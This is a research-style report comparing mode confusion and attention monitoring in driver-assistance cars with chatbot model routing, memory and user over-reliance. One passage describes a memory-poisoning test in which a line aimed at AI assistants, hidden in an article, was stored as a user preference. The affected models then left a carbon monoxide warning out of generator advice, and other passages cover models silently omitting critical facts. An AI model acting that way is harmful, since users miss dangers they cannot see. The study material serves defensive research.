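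Super Cruise alerted drivers when they needed to take over, but in the next few seconds they looked at the road less. The share of glances at the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before the disengagement to 68% in the five seconds after, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. The journal version, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), reports that drivers took an average of 6.1 seconds to start looking at the road more again. The researchers think the drivers were trying to find out why the system had disengaged or what state the car was in.

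In 89% of cases the car returned only steering to the driver and left adaptive cruise control on, the same combination as in the Autopilot crashes. But Super Cruise announced the change and kept centring the car until the driver actively steered. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to start steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it.

The alert did end some distractions, since drivers also looked less at phones and the central touchscreen. The study didn't compare different displays, so it can't show how much of the searching a clearer message would have prevented. It does show that reading an indicator on the instrument panel takes drivers' eyes off the road just as they need to resume steering.

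### Hidden states in chatbots

Chatbots have several states that affect how far a user should rely on an answer.

| What varies | Why it matters | How a user might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web or answering from training data | Training data may be out of date | Links to sources |
| Which model answers, and how long it reasons | Error rates differ | A label, a notice or a menu setting |
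| What the chatbot has stored about the user | It may leave out things the user needs | A list of saved memories in the settings |
| Role-play or factual advice | Role-play may contain invented facts | Earlier messages in the conversation |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a medicine has been recalled. If the chatbot answers from training data, it has no information about a recall announced last week, but it may still give a fluent answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of an AI assistant expected its responses to come from retrieved information rather than training data. People with that expectation would place too much trust in answers about recent events when the assistant hadn't searched for them.

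Automatic switching between models became central to ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac, with ChatGPT answering quickly or reasoning for longer depending on the request. The same month, OpenAI added manual settings and began to show which model had written an answer when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button, The Decoder reported. In September, OpenAI started testing a router that could send a sensitive message to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025).

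A user's knowledge of such a system can go out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan to its reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Users on those plans who had learned in the autumn that harder questions got extra reasoning were now mistaken. The following month, OpenAI accidentally reduced the reasoning time of GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting, as its *Model Release Notes* acknowledge, and did not restore it until 4 February. Users who checked the setting during those weeks would still have seen "Extended", even though the model was spending less time reasoning.

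By November 2026, paying ChatGPT users could choose a thinking level. But if they reach a usage limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Other products are designed to let software choose the model. In June 2026, GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* announced a setting that picks a model based on the request's complexity and model availability, so the same question could go to different models on different days.

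Whether a switch matters depends on how much the models differ. OpenAI compared three models in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. For every 100 answers containing a factual error from the older GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 38 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 32. A user who mistook Luna for Sol would therefore get only slightly more faulty answers than expected, but one who mistook GPT-5.5 Instant for Sol would get about three times as many. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that moving to a higher thinking level should not feel like "switching to a different mode". A seamless change makes ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but it removes a cue about which model is answering.

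We can use the checking rule for chatbot answers to estimate roughly how much it is worth to know which model answered. Suppose again that an error costs $200 and a check costs $5 and catches 60% of errors. Of 100 answers, 80 come from a model that is wrong 2% of the time and 20 from one that is wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is 3.6%, which is too low to justify checking everything, so a user who can't tell the models apart checks nothing and loses $720. A user who can tell them apart checks only the 20 answers from the weaker model, for a total cost of $580. A reliable label therefore saves this user $140, but only if they know what it implies about errors.

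### Anthropic's visible and invisible safeguards

Anthropic tried both visible and hidden changes of state in the same product. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automated checks for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a check flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user was told each time. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Silicon Canals reported that the checks also sent routine questions about cancer and mRNA vaccines to the weaker model.

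For requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic instead made Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune). Researchers and developers objected when they found the policy in the model's 319-page safety document, and within about a day Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and quicker to release. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" in the statement, which Willison quotes.

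The current version shows a notice when the model changes and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that text the user did not type, such as a search result or a stored memory, can trigger the switch. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back, much as Autosteer stayed off after a single override. A user who misses the notice may ask several unrelated questions while believing that Fable is answering, though they could find out by reading the label on any of the answers. OpenAI's 2025 safety router switched models for one message at a time, more like the cars in which lane centring resumes by itself.

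### Stored preferences and role-play

Stored information about the user is harder to notice because it can affect an answer on an unrelated topic. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, changing only what the model had stored about the user. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model more likely to omit something critical. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst affected, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

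The user may never have expressed the preference. Cahyono had the models summarise a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it every time as the user's wish for short answers without warnings. In one later test, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning", with no warning about carbon monoxide. The planted line did not affect GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. These tests measured what the models wrote, and no real users took part, but they show how someone could check every statement in an answer and still miss a danger it omits.

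In role-play, a chatbot's state depends on the conversation. Suppose a user asks it to play a Victorian doctor and later asks whether a remedy is safe. The user may want a real answer but get one in character. The same question means something different in each mode, so this fits the definition of a mode error better than model routing does. The nearest studies look at other kinds of concealment, not at whether people mistake fiction for advice. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tests whether chatbots admit to being AI when a user asks directly. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked to a human-like chatbot, and researchers then showed them its hidden strategy and stored memories.

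### Whether users notice

Users are often wrong about chatbot memory. In interviews reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation. Some started a new chat to "reset" the chatbot after it got stuck on a faulty instruction. A new chat clears the old conversation but leaves saved memories in place, so users may wrongly think they have a fresh start. They may also not know what those memories contain, because ChatGPT initiates far more of the updates than users do, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

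There is less evidence about model switching. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) reports interviews with people who used several AI models, three of whom switched according to the difficulty of the task. One used Gemini's Thinking mode for logical work and its Fast mode to change a single word. These people knew which mode they were using because they had chosen it, so their habits are weak evidence about whether someone would notice a change made by a router.

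Users may not be able to tell from writing style that one model has replaced another. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested software that identifies a model from its writing. When Claude Haiku secretly replaced Claude Sonnet partway through a conversation, the software detected the substitution 54% of the time, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. People might do better or worse than the software. They could also notice a drop in quality, but even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

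None of this research tested whether people check a chatbot's answers less because they are mistaken about its mode. Mode confusion may cause over-reliance on chatbots, as it appears to have done with Autopilot, but this is still a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by switching some participants to a weaker model partway through a session, with or without telling them, and counting how many wrong answers they accept.

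### Indicators, announcements and safer transitions

A permanent indicator should be easier to use in a chatbot than in a car, where reading it can take the driver's eyes off the road. People do sometimes notice such signs. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), participants noticed the travel company Expedia's logo when ChatGPT used its service to find a hotel, and all concluded that their data would go to Expedia. A label that appears only when the user hovers over a button, or a model name given only on request, mainly helps people who already suspect a change.

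The indicator also has to be right. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported in August 2026 that answers were labelled "5.6 Sol" when a GPT-5.5 mini model had written them. A reply on OpenAI's behalf said that its team had improved "this behaviour" and that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models. It did not confirm that the label had been wrong. If the label was wrong, it was worse than having none, because it would have falsely reassured users who checked it.

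Announcing a change when it happens reaches people who don't look at indicators. Super Cruise does this with alerts, and Anthropic does it with a notice in the conversation. Anthropic also lets users turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or chooses another model, so the user cannot miss the change. A car at 70 mph cannot safely pause like this, so Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver steers.

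Few studies have tested these remedies in chatbots. *From Perception to Action* (2026) describes a five-day trial in which 11 people used a prototype chatbot with a visible energy-saving mode, which they often chose for less important tasks. The trial was about energy use, and participants selected the mode themselves, so it does not show whether people notice an automatic change of mode or check the answers more carefully.

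Cahyono tested two remedies for omissions caused by stored preferences, again without real users. The models had a note that the user was anxious and preferred brevity, and the user also asked them to keep the answer simple. The first remedy told the models to keep critical information and to say when they had left out details. The share of Gemini's answers that omitted something critical with no disclaimer fell from 54% to 5%, but the share with any critical omission fell only from 68% to 58%. Most users given an incomplete answer would now know it was incomplete, but would still have to ask for the rest. The second remedy had the models list the essential points before seeing the user's profile, and then write the answer. This restored more of the missing information in four of the five models, so users would depend less on noticing a disclaimer.

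## Attention monitoring: what sensors can and cannot tell

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer from steering force, head position or gaze whether the driver is paying attention. No sensor measures attention directly, so the inference always rests on assumptions. In both BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the monitoring system had classed the driver as attentive in the seconds before impact.

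### From steering force to gaze

The simplest systems measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Torque indicates attention only if it comes from a hand and the person holding the wheel is watching the road. A weight attached to the wheel can also produce torque, and a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. The system can also miss an attentive driver whose light, steady grip applies too little force to register. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in the fatal 2016 Williston crash, and it detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. The sensor provided no evidence during the rest of that time that anyone was supervising the car.

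Some cars have touch sensors in the steering wheel. A light grip is enough to trigger them, but they can't detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road.

A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Software can estimate gaze from the direction of the head, or it can track the eyes themselves. The NTSB gives a maximum eye-tracking error of 4.1 degrees for the camera in Ford's Mustang Mach-E. At about 50 metres, which a car at 70 mph covers in 1.6 seconds, that angle spans a full motorway lane, so the camera can't distinguish a driver looking at a stopped car from one looking at the empty lane beside it. Ford's system sorts gaze into broad zones and counts only gaze towards the windscreen as attentive.

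Even perfect eye tracking would not show what a driver has taken in. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. Eye tracking also would not show whether a driver will act on a hazard they have noticed. The drivers on Volvo's test track saw the object in front of them and still waited for the car to deal with it.

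Ford's camera also does not check whether the driver is drowsy or drunk. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver is steering manually.

### Cameras against steering sensors in 2022

*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a road test by the US motoring organisation AAA, measured how much a driver-facing camera improves monitoring. It compared two cars that used such cameras, a Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise and a Subaru Forester, with two that monitored only steering input, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor the driver, so the result is a poor guide to newer Teslas.

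Four researchers took turns driving each car at 63 mph on a California toll road, by day and by night. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and another car drove in front. For ten minutes at a time, the driver let go of the wheel and simulated distraction under one of two conditions, either keeping their head up while looking down at the bottom of the steering wheel or turning their head and eyes towards the centre console. At each alert, the driver looked at the road for about five seconds and then looked away again.

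The camera-based systems issued an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, and the steering-based systems took about 50 seconds longer. The Tesla's alerts consistently came after 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai's ranged from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. The Subaru alerted drivers 4 seconds sooner when they turned their heads as well as their eyes, which suggests that its system detected a turned head more easily than a lowered gaze. Darkness made no notable difference, because both cameras used infrared.

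AAA also reported that the share of time drivers were engaged was about five times as high with camera-based systems as with steering sensors. That ratio depends on drivers watching the road for five seconds after each alert. If an alert comes after D seconds, the engaged share is 5 / (5 + D). With D at about 7 seconds for the cameras and 57 for the steering sensors, the shares are 42% and 8%. If drivers had watched for 20 seconds after each alert, the shares would have been 74% and 26%, a ratio of less than three. AAA cautions that the percentages are for comparing systems and do not measure how engaged real drivers are.

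The researchers then tried to avoid alerts using only movements of their hands, heads and eyes. They averaged 5 minutes 39 seconds between alerts with the steering-based systems and 2 minutes 15 seconds with the cameras. In three of the four cars they lasted longer at night, which AAA attributes to their practice during the day. Gaze is still the better signal, partly because the researchers had to glance at the road now and then to fool the cameras, whereas a driver can tug a steering wheel without looking up.

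AAA's test measured how soon alerts came. It covered only two cars of each type, and the researchers obeyed every alert at once. The test therefore can't show whether cameras prevent crashes or make ordinary drivers watch the road more.

### Two drivers recorded as attentive

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in its lane on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither it nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and had street lighting, and the NTSB calculated that the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds.

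The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. That makes 1 second on the road and 4 on the screen. (One passage in the NTSB's account puts the time on the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, which does not match the itemised glances.)

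Ford defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. Each of the driver's three glances at the road was long enough to reset it, so the system issued no alert in the last five seconds and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The San Antonio driver never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, which was too short to be of much use. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers looked up from a task inside the car to find a hazard developing. On average, they took about 1.5 seconds to respond after looking away briefly and about 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. The San Antonio driver later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

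The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the Elantra at 72 mph, where roadworks had lowered the limit to 45, and both of the other drivers died. The Mach-E's driver, aged 23, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. At her speed, the stopped cars could have been in view for about 5 seconds, compared with 7.9 at the limit, and a car that swerved round them just ahead of her may have blocked her view for part of that time.

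For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking continuously at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The one image it saved shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object that looks like a phone. The NTSB determined that she was holding it at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators never obtained her phone, so they could conclude only that she was probably using it.

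They used another Mach-E, parked at a Ford site, to test whether the system would have noticed. A driver sat in the same position and looked directly at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system classed his gaze as on the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't see what is between the driver's eyes and the road. The test involved only one driver in a stationary car, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

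A better driver-monitoring camera might not have prevented the deaths in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB blamed the driver's impairment as well as her distraction and over-reliance on the automation, and a drunk driver who keeps her eyes on the road would pass any test based only on gaze.

Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor in the incidents, ArcaMax reported. The lack of defects does not answer the NTSB's criticism, because the NTSB objected to the design of the alert rule, which worked as Ford had designed it. The point about alcohol fits Philadelphia much better than San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk. The driver of the stopped Honda there had a very high blood alcohol level. Ford also said it would take the recommendations "under serious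 consideration", according to Shepardson.

In letters dated April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, among other things, to make the driver monitoring in its new cars warn about short distractions that add up over time and distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with a Level 2 system.

Both cars were running BlueCruise 1.0. *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that the latest version is 1.4 and that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026. Two crashes can show how the monitoring fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

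### Two alert rules compared

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter rule for its top ratings. As the NTSB summarises it, a car must issue an alert when the driver looks away from the road for 3 seconds straight, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks back at the road for 2 seconds.

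The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Both totals include the 4 seconds at the end and a look before each of the two alerts. The lower total counts each of those looks as 5 seconds and the higher as 8, because the data do not show which of Ford's two alert timings applied. But the first look was nearly over when the 30 seconds began, so only about 10 seconds of looking away certainly fall within that period.

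Under Euro NCAP's 3-second limit, the driver would have got each alert two seconds sooner. Whether the 10-second limit would have triggered another alert depends on what he did in the three seconds between the second alert and the start of the detailed recording. If he looked at the road for two of those seconds, the count of seconds spent looking away reset to zero, and the 4 seconds he then spent looking away were too few to trigger an alert. If he did not, and his last long look away had lasted 8 seconds, the count would have reached 10 at least 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 87 metres from the Honda, probably too close to stop, but with some room to brake or swerve.

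The difference between the rules is clearer if a driver repeats the same pattern over and over.

| Repeated pattern | Time spent looking away | Ford's rule | Euro NCAP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 seconds away, 0.4 on the road | 80% | No alert | Alert after about 12 seconds |
| 4.8 seconds away, 0.2 on the road | 96% | No alert | Alert after 3 seconds |
| 2.8 seconds away, 2 on the road | 58% | No alert | No alert |
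| Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | 0% | No alert | No alert |

The first row resembles the San Antonio driver's last few seconds. Under Ford's rule, he could have continued like that for hours. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the system would have flagged him as inattentive, but the driver in the third row satisfies that rule while travelling almost 90 metres at a time without looking at the road.

Both rules use gaze as a proxy for attention, so a driver can satisfy them without paying attention. They differ in how much real supervision they require. Ford's rule required drivers to look at the road for a fifth of a second every five seconds. Under Euro NCAP's rule, a driver who wants to look away for more than a third of the time has to keep looking back at the road for two full seconds, which is long enough to notice and respond to many hazards. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone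 held high on the steering wheel, which a gaze rule alone would miss.

Stricter rules also produce more alerts for drivers who are looking away for a good reason, such as checking a junction. Whether the extra alerts make people safer depends on how drivers respond to them. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard.

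### What a chatbot could observe

A chatbot can't see the user's eyes, but its app can record what the user does on the screen. Several of these actions might suggest over-reliance, but each signal can have a harmless cause or miss some cases.

| Signal | Possible sign of over-reliance | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | The user copies a long answer within seconds | A long pause may mean that the user has left the room |
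| Opened sources | The user opens none of the links | The user may check elsewhere, or open a page without reading it |
| Follow-up questions | The user asks none | Asking the same chatbot if it is sure is not an independent check |
| Edits before use | The user pastes the text unchanged | Edits may improve the style and leave a false claim in place |
| Unbroken acceptance | The user has accepted the last 50 answers | All 50 may have been right |

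With an AI assistant, as in a car, attention is easier to rule out than to confirm. A 300-word answer takes over a minute to read at a normal pace, so someone who pastes it into an email after five seconds has not read it properly. But a user who waits two minutes before pasting it may have been doing something else.

A run of accepted answers is hard to interpret without the chatbot's error rate. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 answers in a row contain no errors, so a user who accepted all 50 may have done nothing wrong. At a 10% error rate, the chance is about 0.5%, so the user almost certainly accepted some mistakes. The maker may know the average error rate, but the rate on one person's questions could be very different.

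Visible effort can mislead too. Like the Philadelphia driver, the people overseeing AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* showed signs of supervising but missed what mattered. An activity log would have made them look diligent, although their checks did not expose the hidden defect.

Researchers can measure how accurate such signals are only if they know which answers were wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, the researchers knew because they had planted the errors themselves. Planting errors is a good way to find promising signals, but a signal that works when every task contains an error may do much worse in ordinary use, where errors are rare. No detector of over-reliance has an established accuracy in ordinary use.

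Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and a user accepts 16 of those without checking. A detector that catches 80% of these 16 cases but also wrongly flags 20% of the other 984 answers would issue about 210 warnings, of which about 13 would be justified. With about fifteen needless warnings for every useful one, most users would soon stop reading them.

Looking away from the road for five seconds at 70 mph is dangerous whether or not the car is about to fail, so a driver monitor has less need to predict failures. Accepting a chatbot's answer quickly does harm only if the answer is wrong, so detecting harmful acceptance requires identifying wrong answers. A chatbot that could do that would do better to correct its answers than to monitor the user.

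A more realistic aim is to combine signs of haste with the stakes of the question. If someone asks about a child's dose of medicine and copies the answer after three seconds, intervening is justified whether or not the answer is right. The checking rule supports this, since a check is worth more when a mistake would do more harm.

### Decisions made off screen

Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether they can take two painkillers together, and both get the same wrong answer. Each reads it for 20 seconds and closes the app. One then phones a pharmacist and the other takes the tablets, but the chatbot's records of the two are identical.

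A car's sensors are where the driver makes decisions, so they can record where the driver looked, whether the driver braked and whether the car hit something. This is how the NTSB could reconstruct the last five seconds in San Antonio. People usually act on a chatbot's advice away from the chatbot, at the chemist's or in a conversation with their boss, and often days later.

Monitoring is more informative when the product also carries out the action. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, the company could count the dangerous commands that testers approved, without inferring anything from reading time. An employer could similarly test staff who approve machine-written summaries by planting known errors and removing them before anyone acted on them. A chatbot for the general public can't safely do this, because some users would act on a planted error before learning it was a test.

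To learn what users do outside the chat, a chatbot's maker would have to look at their other browser tabs, purchases or messages, or ask them later. Monitoring becomes more intrusive as it gets closer to the user's decision. The advice that can do the most damage is often about health or money, where many people would least want to be watched.

Carmakers have faced a milder version of this problem. According to the NTSB, Ford's monitoring module computes the driver's gaze on board and stores a record only when an event such as a crash or hard braking triggers it. The record covers the five seconds before the event and one second after, and includes a single image of the driver. Separate programmes send Ford data such as the car's location and speed, and in some cars whether the driver's eyes are on the road. Drivers have to agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners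 can later opt out and keep the feature. Ford removes identifying details before using the data to evaluate the system, but it can link a particular car to its data for an investigation.

Storing so little data protects drivers but makes crashes harder to explain. The NTSB could not establish the San Antonio driver's full pattern of glances before the last five seconds. It needed Ford's help and a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier to read even those five seconds of data. It now wants NHTSA to require carmakers to record more about their Level 2 systems, including the alerts that drivers receive.

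A chatbot app could copy the more private part of Ford's design by measuring reading time on the user's own device, showing a reminder there if necessary and then deleting the measurement. Nobody would then have a record of how carefully each person reads. But the maker could not find out whether the reminders worked unless some users agreed to share their data.

Employers might want such a file and could use it to judge their staff. That would be risky, because the BlueCruise records showed a drunk driver as fully attentive when she was probably looking at her phone.

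## Reminders, escalating alerts and lockouts

When a monitoring system classifies a driver as inattentive, the car has to get their attention back. Most Level 2 cars use escalation, starting with a mild alert to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving, then strengthening it if they don't respond. Some cars end with a lockout, which temporarily stops the driver from using the system. Chatbot makers have mostly adopted only the mildest step, a message that suggests a break or reminds users that they are talking to a machine.

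### Autopilot's alert sequence

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers were from IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, which also ran the Volvo trial. Participants had 90 minutes of training, including an hour on the road, and cameras in the car recorded their hands, eyes and activities. At the time, Autopilot inferred attention only from the steering wheel and did not use the cabin camera, and its alerts had four stages.

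| Stage | On the touchscreen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, request to turn the wheel slightly | None | None |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | As in stage 2 | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon, message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Car slows down and locks the driver out |

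The first alert stage could last about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel roughly 470 metres. The alert was silent and appeared on a screen in the middle of the dashboard, so a driver looking at a phone could easily miss it. Autopilot sometimes escalated faster, and three times it jumped from the first stage straight to the last.

Drivers could stop the alerts without looking at the road by nudging the wheel, rolling one of its dials or pressing a stalk. In 126 cases the driver moved the wheel with a knee or another body part.

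Escalating alerts also can't help a driver until they start. In 9 of 11 early Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car issued no alert until the last minute before impact, and in four it issued none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023).

### How 14 drivers changed in a month

The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended during the silent first stage, after an average of three seconds. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

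| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rates are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. By the fourth week, first-stage alerts were 26% more frequent than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 38%. Escalated alerts were 64% less frequent, with a wide interval of 23% to 83% because there were so few of them.

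Mueller and colleagues also examined what drivers did during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent on phones, food, conversation and other activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

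In week 4, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking somewhere other than the road or the touchscreen, mostly downwards. Time spent looking at the touchscreen fell by 8 points, so the share of time spent watching the road probably changed very little.

The drivers also did not spend less time breaking the system's rules. Multiplying the estimated alert rates by the estimated average durations gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. Alerts had become more frequent but shorter.

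### Learning the timer or learning the lesson

The drivers may have worked out how long they could ignore the car. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, owners who regularly used such systems tended to find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse. A driver who feels that way has a reason to wait for the reminder, nudge the wheel and go back to the phone. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, attributes this behavior to training. He says that people who are trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that.

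Mueller draws a more hopeful conclusion in the same press release, calling escalating alerts "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The drivers disliked the later stages and learned within weeks to avoid them by nudging the wheel. Similar consequences might also teach drivers to watch the road, provided the car can detect whether they are watching it.

The two interpretations are compatible, because the drivers learned to do what the sensor required. The alerts got them to comply, but there is little sign that they supervised the car any better as a result. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage alert and 74% in the ten seconds after it. During the alert the figure fell to 56%, because the reminder drew their eyes to the touchscreen.

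Gaze monitoring would at least encourage drivers to look in the right direction. The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio shows the limits of this, since glances of a fifth of a second were enough to pass Ford's camera check. Fortune (2024) quotes Missy Cummings as saying that a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away".

The study did not measure whether the drivers became safer. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing them with short ones could prevent some crashes. In more than half of the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, so someone who looks up every three seconds would have a chance to see it. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. Mueller and colleagues suggest shortening the lapses further by starting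 the alerts sooner and escalating them faster, but they say this still needs testing.

The reminders were also a crude indicator of whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as Tesla's rules required, but was applying too little force for the system to detect.

### The driver with 12 lockouts

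The fall from nine lockouts a week to one is weaker evidence of deterrence than it appears, because one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Another had two, two more had one each, and the remaining ten drivers had none. The first driver must have had at least five of the nine lockouts in the first week, since the others had only four between them all month. The downward trend therefore largely reflects one driver, who might have improved after a bad first week anyway.

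That driver still lost access to Autopilot 12 times in a month, so the punishment was slow to work. It was also mild, because a lockout lasted only until the end of the trip, which might be a few minutes away.

Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds after losing it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they had missed the message or did not understand it. The drivers may also not have known what they did to cause the lockout, and a lockout can deter only people who know that. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the sequence began. These drivers may have believed they were obeying the rules, or been too absorbed in something else to notice the alert, but the video showed where drivers were looking in only five of the 16 cases.

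Every participant drove a car with the full sequence, so the study cannot separate the effects of the lockouts, the tones and growing familiarity with a new car. Twelve of the 14 participants were men, and a month is too short to show whether the changes last. A better experiment would randomly assign new owners to cars with alerts alone or with alerts and lockouts, and film whole trips, including the long stretches without an alert.

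### The 2023 recall as a natural test

Tesla's December 2023 recall came closer to an experiment on that scale. It covered 2,031,220 cars and strengthened both the alerts and the lockout through a software update. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy.

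| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that automatic steering had switched off | Optional setting that makes a steering override switch off the cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
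| Drivers stopped paying attention later | One-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
| Drivers missed the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

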